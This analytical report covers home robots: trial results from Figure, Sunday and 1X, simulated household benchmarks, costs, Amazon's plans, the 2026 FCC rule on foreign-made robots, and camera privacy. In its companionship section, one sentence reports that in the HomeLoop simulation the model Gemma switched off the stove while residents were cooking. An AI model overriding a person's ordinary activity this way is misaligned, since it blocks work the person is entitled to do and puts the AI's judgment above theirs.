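- To make the bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into the top third of the bed and leave the cover flat.

Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, 爱范儿 reported.

This was a demanding test. Figure had trained the robot on tidying, folding and bed-making at other sites, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding in the test were absent from that training data. The result therefore shows that the robot can do a chore it was trained on in an unfamiliar home, but not that it could do a chore Figure had never taught it.

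Figure attributes the result to Index, its large collection of data on human behavior. The company trained a second model on the same chores without Index, and it succeeded 9 percent of the time. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit of Index, because the second model started from random values. Engineers more often start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for the previous version of Helix. Still, no single chore in the test made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so the robot seems to have learned something general about handling objects and not just these three chores.

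Sunday Robotics, another California startup, chose to do one chore very reliably. In July 2026 it announced that its wheeled robot, Memo, could fold laundry in unfamiliar homes with more than 99 percent success, including clothes it had not trained on (IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026)). The company deliberately made the test difficult. According to the robotics site humanoid.guide, Memo handled inside-out pants, blackout curtains, 8XL shirts and baby clothes, and when someone knocked the clothes to the floor mid-fold, it picked them up and continued.

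Sunday's training method partly addresses Brooks's complaint that video leaves out what a hand feels. Volunteers do housework in gloves that have almost the same structure and sensors as Memo's hands, so the company can transfer their movements to the robot fairly directly. The gloves may also record some of the contact forces that a camera misses, depending on what the sensors measure. Memo then practices on Sunday's own test equipment and improves by correcting its mistakes.

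### Why small errors ruin long chores

Small risks multiply over a long chore, as in the 100-step example for Sprout. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any failure ruins the job, a robot finishes a 20-step chore with probability *p*²⁰. For a chore that the robot does once a day:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole chore | Failures in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | About 10 |
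| 99% | 82% | 5 or 6 |
| 99.9% | 98% | Fewer than 1 |

An owner would probably give up on a robot that failed every third day, even though it did 98 percent of the steps correctly.

A robot can finish many more chores if it can correct its mistakes. If it notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its chance of completing each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A robot that gets 98 percent of steps right on the first try and repairs half its errors completes 99 percent of steps and 82 percent of chores. If it repairs nine errors in ten, with the same first-try success rate, it completes 99.8 percent of steps and 96 percent of chores.

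Figure's robot showed some ability to recover from mistakes. When a grasp or a fold went wrong, it sometimes stepped back, changed its stance or walked to the other side of the bed to continue. Rivière and Denain noted that Physical Intelligence's robot often failed on its first try. Such failures matter less if the robot succeeds on its second try.

However, a robot cannot undo some errors, such as breaking a glass, or correct errors it has not noticed. Researchers are working on the second problem. *Foresight* (2026), for example, presents a method for detecting when a robot is failing at a long task. In the simulated chores used for one of the paper's tests, a successful attempt took an average of 427 decisions by the robot's model, so there were many chances for error.

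A robot can also recover from an error with help from a remote operator. In the example above, a robot that repairs nine errors in ten would need help about 20 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04 times per chore, or once in 25 chores. A robot that repairs none of its errors would need help about ten times in 25 chores. The makers of both robots could advertise that their robots always finish the job, but the maker of the second would have to employ ten times as many operators.

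A robot's usefulness also depends on how much one mistake affects the rest of the chore. In laundry, a badly folded shirt does not spoil the next one. If Memo folds each garment correctly 99 percent of the time, about 14 percent of 15-item loads will contain at least one mistake, but nearly every load will have at least 14 well-folded items. Tidying up is similar. Figure would have scored a robot that put away 13 of 14 toys as a failure, but most parents would be pleased with it. Figure's 56 percent success rate may therefore understate how useful the robot would be at tidying. In cooking, however, a missed step can ruin the whole meal, and the robot cannot start again with the same ingredients.

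### Household benchmarks

Companies choose the chores and homes for their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers try to solve this with benchmarks, which give every robot the same tasks, usually in simulation.

The broadest test of robots doing housework is probably the BEHAVIOR Challenge. In 2026 it had 100 household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes one of the entries. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a movable trunk and two arms. Its score for each task is the fraction of the goals it meets. It has to finish within one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations, which is nearly six minutes.

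*Foresight* reports that a revised version of π0.5 won in 2025 with a score of 26 percent on 50 tasks. That score included partial credit, so the robot fully completed at most about a quarter of its attempts. In 2026 the organizers doubled the number of tasks and tightened the time limit, which had been twice the human average. The 2025 score is therefore a useful starting point but doesn't measure what robots can do now.

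The simulated robot in BEHAVIOR has only simple grippers, much like Sprout's, yet human operators used it to record 200 demonstrations of each of the 100 activities. For these chores, at least in simulation, software seems to limit the robot more than its grippers do. Simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones, so this does not refute Brooks, but it suggests that robots may be able to do a good deal of housework before anyone builds a humanlike hand.

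The benchmark is a better test of long chores than of unfamiliar homes. It uses only seven house layouts, four of them new in 2026, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-place entry.

For more recent scores on individual tasks, there is RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026), published in September, reports an average of 78 percent on single skills. The results for particular tasks, with 50 attempts at each, vary enormously:

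| Simulated task | Success |
|---|---|
| Close the refrigerator | 96% |
| Scrub a cutting board | 90% |
| Load a dishwasher | 54% |
| Turn off the stove | 46% |
| Prepare coffee | 22% |
| Sear meat | 16% |
| Pack identical lunches | 6% |

The tasks with the lowest scores all require the robot to do several different things in order. Length alone does not explain the pattern, though, because turning off a stove is a single action and scrubbing a cutting board is not. With 50 attempts, each percentage could be off by ten points or more. Even allowing for that error, a robot with scores like these could not do kitchen work unaided.

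### What robots do in customers' homes

Memo has the best results from ordinary households so far. In the fall of 2026, Sunday placed Memo in 20 homes the robot had never entered, chosen from a waiting list. Over several weeks it completed 121 folding sessions and handled 1,860 items of clothing, with no extra training for each home and no hardware failures (周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). It worked without teleoperation for 99.8 percent of its time on the task.

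That last figure measures time, so it does not show how many sessions needed help. Sunday says an average intervention lasted less than three minutes. Assuming each session took one hour, the 121 sessions would have lasted 121 hours, with operators in control for about 15 minutes. That would mean at least five interventions, or about one for every 24 sessions, which would still be a very good rate. The figure also does not cover how neatly the robot folded or whether anyone in the household had to tidy up after it.

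The trial was small in other ways. Each home had an average of six sessions, enough to find common problems but not rare ones, such as those that kept Astro from general sale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sunday had planned to select 50 households for late 2026, so it had reached fewer than half of them when it published these results. People who read the announcement also asked whether Memo could do anything except fold. Rivière and Denain mention an earlier demonstration in which it handled cutlery, but the results from the 20 homes cover only laundry.

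The best-known humanoid for the home is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In July 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that it was due to arrive in American homes at the end of the year and that operators would steer it at first. By late October it was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026). 1X offers remote supervision by one of its experts for chores that the robot cannot yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an assessment from MIT Technology Review which suggests that this includes most chores. The company has not disclosed how many robots it has shipped.

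NEO's main difficulty does not seem to be its hardware. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes its new hands, which have tendons, touch sensors and careful control of force, but concludes that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy to use them. Rivière and Denain similarly judged that NEO did not appear to be acting autonomously when 1X showed it watering plants. NEO may still be worth having for someone who doesn't mind a remote operator doing the chores, though an operator who can see into the home raises privacy concerns. Its sales will be evidence of demand for remote-controlled help rather than of progress in autonomy.

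Other companies are at an earlier stage. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, a robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms (PYMNTS, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). Preorders show that some people are interested but not that the robot works. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported in October that a San Francisco company is betting on using humanoids in a home-cleaning service instead of selling them. Customers would not have to maintain a robot, and the company could send a person along to help it. Figure rented the homes for its test, so its results do not show how its robot would perform over months with a family.

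Robots have done best where the work is uniform. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the clients' quality checks. Amazon's own Vulcan warehouse robot handles a wide variety of items almost as fast as a person, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind are more than 99 percent reliable. But Vulcan works in an area without people, barely moves from its place and calls for human help when it cannot handle something. Amazon has therefore shown that it can build a dependable robot arm, but not yet one that can work in a bedroom.

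### Laundry, general housework and companionship

The evidence now favors the supporters of home robots on narrow chores. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain classed laundry folding and bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", meaning that robots had most of the necessary abilities but had not yet reached homes. Memo's trial has since moved laundry into what they would call a pilot deployment. Laundry folding and cleaning top surveys of what people want from a home robot, and Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that did both with more than 90 percent reliability would open up a large consumer market. Memo appears to have met that standard for folding, but no robot has met it for cleaning.

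This success hardly contradicts Brooks, who did not count folding towels as a test of dexterity and expected practical robots to have wheels. But it weakens the broader commercial argument that home robots have no useful work to do.

For general housework, the critics are still right. To take over a household's chores, a robot must be able to do dozens of them. Figure's robot attempted only three, all of which it had trained for, and finished 56 percent of its attempts. In February, Rivière and Denain found no robot that could clean a kitchen from start to finish. Figure's could load a dishwasher, but not with forks or knives, and nobody had shown a robot removing a trash bag from its bin and tying it. Rivière and Denain rated cooking simple meals "early research stage", their lowest category. *ZimaBlue*'s scores for coffee and packed lunches suggest that kitchen tasks remained difficult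 in September, at least for that model.

Robots are also typically two to ten times slower than people at household tasks. Rivière and Denain do not think this matters much, because a robot can work while its owner is out, but that is only true if the robot can be left alone. If someone has to stay nearby in case it fails, a robot that takes five times as long to do a chore is worse than no help.

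Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these demonstrations and dependable housework. The gap could close quickly. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of data from Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and found that their errors in predicting a robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. Better predictions should produce more successful chores, but Figure has not shown how many more. Its results are therefore not enough to calculate when a robot will reach 99 percent, or to tell whether more data alone will get it there.

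A companion robot that rarely handles objects is the easiest of the three to build. Rivière and Denain found that navigation is much more mature than manipulation, largely because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Amazon could probably build such a companion now with what it learned from Astro and Sprout, so the technical objections mostly don't apply to it.

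Even a companion robot would need good judgment about when to act. In seven of the eight homes used for one test in the *HomeLoop* simulation, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. A robot without hands could do the same through a smart-home connection, which Amazon's would presumably have through Alexa.

Putting toys in a basket is the chore in Figure's test that best suits Sprout. Fauna would still have to supply the missing software for handling objects, but it could attempt the chore without a taller robot or better fingers.

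## What a home robot would cost and where it could be made

A robot that only put toys in a basket would have to be cheap, but robots with arms are still expensive. Amazon has not given a price for its next home robot, and the prices of its existing machines vary too widely to be a good guide. Astro's regular price was about $1,450, while Fauna charges laboratories about $50,000 for Sprout. Since July 2026 Amazon has also had to consider where to build the robot, because American regulators no longer authorize most new robots made abroad.

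### What rival robots cost

Most rivals fall between Astro and Sprout. These are mainly the makers' launch or preorder prices, which they may have changed since:

| Robot | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Astro | Wheeled robot without arms | $1,450 |
| Roborock Saros Z70 | Robot vacuum with a small folding arm | About $2,600 (2025) |
| Unitree R1 | Small humanoid, mainly for developers | From $5,900 (2025) |
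| Weave's laundry robot | Robot that folds clothes | About $8,000 (2026) |
| Unitree G1 | Small humanoid, mainly for research | From $16,000 (2024) |
| 1X NEO | Humanoid for the home | $20,000, or $499 a month (2025) |
| Sprout | Small humanoid for developers | About $50,000 (2026) |

The R1, from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 25 kg and has 26 joints, so it is close to Sprout in size and complexity, but it costs less than an eighth as much. The cheapest R1 has no working hands, and Fauna's price for Sprout also covers software and support for a small number of buyers. Still, the gap suggests that parts account for only a modest share of Sprout's price, and that Amazon could sell a similar robot for much less if it built enough of them.

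### Where the money goes

Actuators, with their gears and sensors, are usually the biggest expense in a humanoid, which needs one for every powered joint. Sprout has 29. Even at $50 each, which would be very cheap for a joint that has to support a robot's weight, they would cost $1,450, the price of an Astro. A wheeled base saves so much money because it replaces two legs full of strong actuators with a few simple motors.

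The next difficulty is the computer, because a robot that runs a vision-language-action model needs far more computing power than Astro, and Limp thought Amazon had overbuilt Astro's hardware. Amazon could run part of the model in its data centers and put a cheaper computer in the robot. But it would then pay for computing as long as the customer used the robot, and the robot would lose some abilities whenever the internet connection failed.

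Batteries add less to the cost. A robot that draws 150 watts for three and a half hours uses about half a kilowatt-hour. Large buyers such as carmakers pay around $100 per kilowatt-hour for battery packs, roughly a tenth of what they paid in 2010. A small custom pack costs several times more per kilowatt-hour, but still only a few hundred dollars in total.

If Amazon sells few robots, the development cost per robot can exceed the cost of all these parts together. More than 800 people were working on Astro in early 2021. If each cost Amazon $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is a guess, one year of their work cost $200 million. That is $40,000 per robot if Amazon sells 5,000 robots and $200 if it sells a million. Amazon therefore has to choose between charging early buyers for the development, as Fauna does, and absorbing the cost in the hope of selling many more robots.

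Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had dropped by about 40 percent in a year, to between $30,000 and $150,000 depending on the model. Chinese makers have since cut prices further, partly by building smaller machines and partly by buying motors, gears and batteries from many competing suppliers nearby. Brooks guesses that prices might eventually fall to a quarter of their current level, which would put a robot like NEO at about $5,000.

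### How much work would justify the price

One way to judge a price is to compare the robot with paid household help. Suppose that a robot lasts three years, or 156 weeks, and that help costs $30 an hour:

| Price | Cost per week | Paid help it must replace each week |
|---|---|---|
| $1,450 | $9 | About 20 minutes |
| $8,000 | $51 | 1.7 hours |
| $20,000 | $128 | 4.3 hours |
| $50,000 | $321 | 10.7 hours |

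The number of hours a $20,000 robot would have to save each week to cover its price depends heavily on the assumptions. If it lasted five years, it would have to replace only 2.6 hours of work a week. If it lasted three years and did work the owner would otherwise do, it would have to save 8.5 hours a week, with the owner's time valued at $15 an hour.

The table also leaves out running costs. If *P* is the price, *s* the weekly cost of subscriptions and repairs, and *w* the hourly value of the work, the robot must save (*P*/156 + *s*)/*w* hours a week to break even. With a $20 monthly subscription, the $1,450 robot must save about 28 minutes a week. Repairs costing 10 percent of the price each year would raise the time the $20,000 robot must save from 4.3 hours a week to about 5.6. Time the owner spends rescuing the robot or redoing its work must also be subtracted from the time saved.

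Laundry folding, the chore that robots do best, would save little time. In the trial described earlier, Sunday's Memo handled about 15 items per session. If a person takes 30 seconds to fold each item, two sessions a week would save about 15 minutes. That time is worth $7.50 a week at the rate in the table, or about $1,170 over three years. On these assumptions, a robot that only folded laundry would have to cost less than Astro to pay for itself in three years. People who hate folding, or whose hands hurt when they do it, might pay far more, but most households would need the robot to do several chores before an $8,000 price made sense.

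1X can use remote operators to fill gaps in NEO's abilities, but at the robot's $499 monthly fee it could not profitably have them do most of a family's housework. If operators earn $20 an hour, the fee would pay for about 25 hours of their time a month, less than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself.

Comparing a robot's cost with that of paid help makes less sense when the robot is a companion. People do not value a dog by the hour, and a lonely person might happily pay $50 a week for a robot that did no housework, as long as it stayed interesting.

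### How Amazon might make money from a robot

Amazon has often sold hardware for little or no profit. Jeff Bezos told the BBC in 2012 that the company sold its Kindle readers and tablets at cost and aimed to make money when people used them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion from 2017 through 2021. Those losses came from many products, so they are weak evidence about Astro, and they are too old to establish whether the business loses money today.

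According to the Journal, Amazon justified such losses with an internal measure called "downstream impact", an estimate of how much more customers would spend with the company after buying a device. But many people used their Echo speakers mainly for free services such as alarms and weather reports.

With a robot, Amazon would be making the same bet with much more money at stake. Suppose Amazon spends $5,000 to build and deliver each robot and sells it for $4,500. If Amazon makes a 5 percent profit on shopping, the owner would have to buy $10,000 worth of extra goods to cover the $500 loss, or about $64 worth a week for three years. Few households would spend that much more just because a robot offered to reorder household supplies.

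Subscriptions look more promising. Astro's autonomous patrols required a Ring plan at $20 a month, or $720 over three years, about half the robot's price. A similar fee would recover the $500 in 25 months if the service cost nothing to provide. Alexa+ would probably bring in less. Amazon introduced it at $19.99 a month but made it free with a Prime membership, which many people who would buy a robot from Amazon presumably already have. Amazon could also charge for new chores as it develops them, or for help from remote operators.

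Amazon has announced none of this. Given its history, it could plausibly sell the robot below cost, particularly the first few thousand, from which it would also collect training data if their owners agreed. But a discount of a few hundred dollars would not make a $20,000 robot affordable. To reach ordinary households, Amazon has to make the robot much cheaper to build. The job advertisement for Fauna's hardware manager is consistent with that, since it sets a target of cutting the cost of parts by more than half.

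### The July 2026 rule on foreign-made robots

Amazon published that advertisement in May 2026. Ten weeks later, the US government restricted the most obvious way to reach the target, having the robot built in Asia from Asian parts.

Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added "advanced robotic devices" made abroad to its Covered List of equipment that it may not authorize. The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that it must follow the determinations of national security agencies, which had concluded that foreign-made robots posed unacceptable risks to supply chains and cybersecurity.

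The rule, which took effect immediately, depends on where a company makes a robot, regardless of the company's nationality. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, it applies even to an American company that designs a robot at home and builds it in an allied country such as Canada or Japan.

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

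- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, by following commands, responding to its sensors, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

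The definition counts Bluetooth as a network connection and covers robots whose software runs in a distant data center, so a company cannot avoid the rule by moving the robot's AI model to the cloud. It fits Astro, Sprout, and almost any other robot Amazon might plausibly build for the home. The FCC has confirmed that it includes ordinary robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

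The rule excludes drones, which have their own entry on the list, as well as connected cars, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, fixed industrial robots, and regulated medical devices such as powered wheelchairs and surgical robots. These exclusions are of little use to a company making a general household robot, though a robot designed purely as a mobility aid might qualify for the medical exclusion.

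### Robots that already had authorization

Companies may keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorized before July 28, and people may keep using the robots they own. A model without authorization gets no exemption, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), even if it was in development or in a warehouse by that date.

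Makers have much less freedom to change an older model. The FCC's rules would have blocked even security patches, so on the same day the agency issued a waiver for software updates that protect customers or keep the robot working. Authorized robots can receive these updates until at least January 1, 2029 (FCC, 2026). Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and Cooley (2026) expects the FCC to refuse one if the change would improve the robot's performance or replace an American part with a foreign one.

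Astro's owners should therefore be able to get security fixes for at least two more years if Amazon chooses to supply them. If Fauna obtained authorization for Sprout by July 28, it can keep selling the current version, wherever it makes the robot. But the intermediate robot in Amazon's job advertisements, with a lighter structure and cheaper parts, would almost certainly count as a new model.

### What counts as American-made

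The FCC treats a robot as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product", a term from federal purchasing rules. To qualify, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for robots delivered from 2029 onward. K&L Gates gives the later figure as 70 percent, but Sidley cites the regulation for 75.

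A robot that passes this test is outside the rule and needs only the usual FCC authorization. But the test is difficult to pass. Sidley notes that parts from allied countries count as foreign, and Morgan Lewis adds that parts of unknown origin generally do too. The test compares only the cost of components, so American wages for final assembly do not count.

Whether a robot passes could depend on its actuators. A robot with $6,000 worth of components might include 29 imported actuators at $100 each, or $2,900 in total. Even if every other part were American, the domestic share would be only $3,100 ÷ $6,000, or 52 percent. If the imported actuators cost $50 each instead, the domestic share would rise to $3,100 ÷ $4,550, or 68 percent, and the robot would pass until the end of 2028 but fail in 2029. A company that wants to meet the 2029 threshold would probably need American actuators, which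 few firms make in large numbers.

No major robot vacuum maker currently reaches 65 percent, according to Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower*. Neither does Matic, which assembles its vacuums in California. A humanoid has many more motors than a vacuum, so it would probably be harder to build mainly from American parts.

Lawyers disagree about a possible way around the component test. Federal purchasing rules waive it for commercial off-the-shelf goods, which are ordinary products sold in quantity to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that a mass-market robot could therefore only have to be manufactured in the United States, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* also describes the waiver as part of the standard.

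Alden, a research fellow at a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, argues against this reading. The waiver applies to what the government acquires, while the Covered List concerns what companies may import and sell. The FCC's published guidance also seems to favor the stricter view, since K&L Gates reports that it exempts only robots that exceed the 65 percent threshold. Even under the looser reading, a new model would have trouble qualifying, because no company can have sold it in quantity before the FCC authorizes it. Amazon would take a considerable risk by designing a robot around this waiver.

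### Conditional Approval

A company that fails the test can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots from the list. Morgan Lewis reports that the application must identify the company's owners and directors, list every component with its country of origin, and explain why the company does not already make the robot in the United States. It must also include a plan with dates for manufacturing there, covering investment, hiring and factory space, and the company must report its progress every quarter.

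The department has approved some robots. On September 9, 2026, only six weeks after the rule took effect, the FCC announced approvals for four robot lawn mowers from Husqvarna, a Swedish company (Vacuum Wars, *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*). The rule never applied to models with earlier authorization or to mowers that people already owned, although *Your Husqvarna Robot Lawn Mower May Have Been Illegal In The US* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes Husqvarna's mowers as banned until recently.

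Amazon has been through a similar process with its routers. The FCC put foreign-made consumer routers on the list on March 23, 2026. On April 22, the FCC (2026) announced a Conditional Approval, valid until October 31, 2027, for routers from Amazon's eero brand and its Leo satellite service. Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Leo Routers Exempt from FCC Ban* reported that applicants had to submit a plan to make routers in the United States, but the FCC released no details of Amazon's plan.

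These approvals are encouraging for Amazon, though a robot could be harder to get approved than a router or a lawn mower. Morrison Foerster considers an application very unlikely to succeed if the supply chain depends significantly on China, even if the company promises to move production. It also notes that the companies approved so far in other categories are mostly from the United States and its allies. Amazon is American, but its robot might depend on Chinese actuators.

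Companies must apply for approval by January 1, 2028, with a detailed list of components. If Amazon does not settle the design of its mass-market robot by the end of 2027, it may have to meet the domestic test instead, just before the threshold rises to 75 percent. Morgan Lewis says that an approval can apply to a whole class of devices from one company, so Amazon might apply with its intermediate robot and seek terms broad enough to cover the mass-market one. Amazon is not known to have chosen this strategy.

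### Changes since August

The government has made small changes to the rule but has not withdrawn it. In August it narrowed the entry for power inverters, which it had added on the same day as robots, but did not change the entry for robots. In October the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorized robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This was probably the waiver for Intel's factory robots described in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

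Wiley's lawyers describe a separate restriction that took effect on October 13. The FCC now refuses to authorize certain devices with processing chips from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei, no matter where the devices are assembled. Amazon would have to check its robot's chips even if it built the robot in the United States.

As of early December 2026, no robot maker appears to have challenged the robot entry in court. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese drone maker DJI is suing over its place on the list. A ruling in that case might affect how far the government can use the list against other products.

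### Protection from rivals, and a problem for Amazon

The rule helps Amazon by holding back new Chinese competitors. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that Chinese robot makers fear the rule will keep their future models out of the American market. For comparison, China's exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent after the U.S. government listed them, according to customs data cited by Tom's Hardware. The effect on robots will probably be smaller at first, since DJI faced measures that named the company, and Alden notes that Unitree can still sell its existing G1.

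Protection from foreign-made robots will grow as the authorized models age. A Chinese company can sell its 2026 humanoid in America in 2029, but it can't sell an improved successor unless it gets approval or moves production. Korean companies such as Samsung and LG face the same obstacle with robots they make in Korea, and so does Picea, the Chinese owner of iRobot, with new Roomba models.

For its own robot, Amazon has to weigh that protection against higher costs. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The estimate is for a full-size robot and reflects the industry as it was then, and Amazon could avoid many of the expensive parts by using wheels or fewer joints. But on a $5,000 robot, even a small part of that difference would wipe out the savings Amazon hopes to get from cheaper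 components.

Amazon could respond by seeking a Conditional Approval, building the robot in the United States with more American parts, or launching first in another country, where the rule does not apply. It could also simplify the robot, because one with wheels and a single arm needs fewer actuators and would be easier to make mainly from domestic components. The rule gives Amazon one more reason to prefer such a robot to a humanoid with legs. However, the company's job advertisements predate the rule, so they cannot show whether it has changed its plans.

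A trial in homes may be easier to arrange than a product launch. Alden writes that a company can currently import up to 4,000 units of a model for genuine testing or product development without the usual authorization. Amazon wanted "thousands of units" of the intermediate robot, which is about the same scale. It could not sell them as ordinary products, and it would have to satisfy the FCC that placing them with families was a test. The FCC has proposed cutting the allowance for foreign-made robots to 40. If it does, Amazon could import enough robots for a laboratory, but not for the large-scale home trial it has advertised.

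## Privacy and security of a robot with cameras

A trial that placed thousands of Amazon's robots with families would put thousands of moving cameras in their homes, and Amazon's job advertisement mentions data collection as part of the trial. The company has not disclosed what its next robot will record, but all robots that move around a house and take orders from the people in it need much the same information. Amazon already handles such information from Alexa speakers and from the cameras of Ring, the home-security company it bought in 2018.

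### What the robot has to record

| Information | Why the robot needs it | Can it stay on the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the rooms | To find its way | Yes |
| Camera images | To avoid obstacles and handle objects | Yes for navigation, but a large AI model needs an expensive onboard computer |
| Faces | To find a particular person or notice a stranger | Yes, as on Astro |
| Voices | To take orders | Only partly if a language model in the cloud interprets them |
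| Routines | To be nearby when useful and out of the way otherwise | Yes |

A map shows the size of a home and how its rooms connect. The labeled maps described in Amazon's job advertisements would also identify objects, such as a crib or a hospital bed, that a geometric map shows only as boxes. A crib label helps a robot keep quiet near a baby. It could also help Amazon sell diapers, though the company has not said it would use maps that way.

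Face recognition affects people who never agreed to it, because the robot has to measure a visitor's face before it can classify the visitor as unknown. The software usually turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures its distance from the embeddings of enrolled people. If even the closest match is farther away than a set threshold, the software classifies the person as a stranger. If the threshold is too low, the robot may treat an enrolled family member as an intruder, and if it is too high, the robot may mistake an intruder for a family member.

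Astro did much of this work on board, but Ring's Drone Cam, Amazon's newest moving camera, depends on the cloud. Ring announced the $249.99 camera, which flies around the home, on November 10, 2026, two days after CNBC's report about the Personal Robotics Group. It also announced the Rover Cam, a $999.99 workplace patrol robot that it developed from Astro. Both belong to a new division, Ring Robotics, according to Inquisitr's *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (2026). Ring had struggled to make a practical drone for less than $250 until it started again with a simpler, cloud-dependent design. Without Wi-Fi, the drone can only land.

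Amazon would face the same temptation with a household robot, and if it gave in, it would send more pictures of the home to a data center.

Collecting training data is the other main reason for images to leave the robot. Sprout records 30 camera images a second, so a full three-hour battery charge would produce about 324,000. People may have to look at some of these images to label them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers had shared pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, in online groups. iRobot said the robots' users had agreed to the recording. Families in an Amazon trial would presumably sign an agreement too, but the Roomba case shows that they would have little control over the images once workers elsewhere could open them.

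### The Astro leak of 2021

When Amazon introduced Astro in September 2021, Vice reported on leaked development documents that described how the robot was meant to guard a home. On patrol it would move between "scan points", the places with the best view of each room, and schedule the next patrol for an hour later. If it met someone it did not recognize, it would try for up to 30 seconds to identify the person. It would then follow the stranger, record sound and video, and upload them for the owner. Owners could turn this function off.

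The documents also called for the robot to learn its customers' behavior. It would build a heat map of busy places, such as doorways and the kitchen, where people might bump into it. The robot would normally stay 1 to 1.5 meters from a person but come within 40 centimeters when someone was buying from Amazon, so the customer could see the screen.

One person who had worked on Astro called its detection of people "unreliable at best" and its use for home security laughable. Another called the robot "a privacy nightmare". These faults can make each other worse, since a guard robot that is bad at recognizing people will follow and record the wrong ones.

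An Amazon spokeswoman told Vice that the claims about Astro's performance, mast and safety systems were inaccurate. She cited tens of thousands of hours of testing and a review of the face recognition by Ayanna Howard, an outside expert in algorithmic bias. Her response addressed the complaints about quality more than the objection to the patrols. Amazon had no reason to deny the patrols, because it was advertising them, in friendlier language, as a way to check on the house. The documents concerned a robot in development, so they don't prove that Astro did all of this in customers' homes.

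Amazon's stated safeguards were fairly strong for a device of that time:

- Astro processed the images it used for navigation on board, and it stored and compared faces there too.
- Owners could mark rooms as out of bounds.
- One button turned off the cameras, the microphones and the robot's ability to move.
- A light on the mast turned green when Astro was streaming video to the cloud and blue when it was sending a voice request.

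Amazon also promised that Astro would stream no images or video while exploring or navigating, according to PetaPixel's *Amazon Astro* (2021). That promise did not cover paid autonomous patrols, which automatically saved video clips to Ring's cloud storage. The light helped only people who knew what its colors meant, and a babysitter or plumber might not.

### The government's cases over Alexa and Ring

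The best evidence of how Amazon treats recordings from the home comes from two cases announced in May 2023 by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Amazon settled both and denied breaking the law, so the government never had to prove its allegations at trial.

In the Ring case, the FTC alleged that any employee or contractor could watch customers' private videos. Over several months, one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring did not monitor who was watching, so it could not establish how many others had done the same. It had also used customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent.

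The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete videos and face embeddings it had obtained before 2018, along with any algorithms derived from them. Ring also had to set up a security program with strict controls on human viewing of videos. The FTC later sent 117,044 customers a total of more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

Some of this happened before Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, and Amazon can fairly say it inherited a badly run company. But Ring did not introduce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, until 2019, about a year after the purchase.

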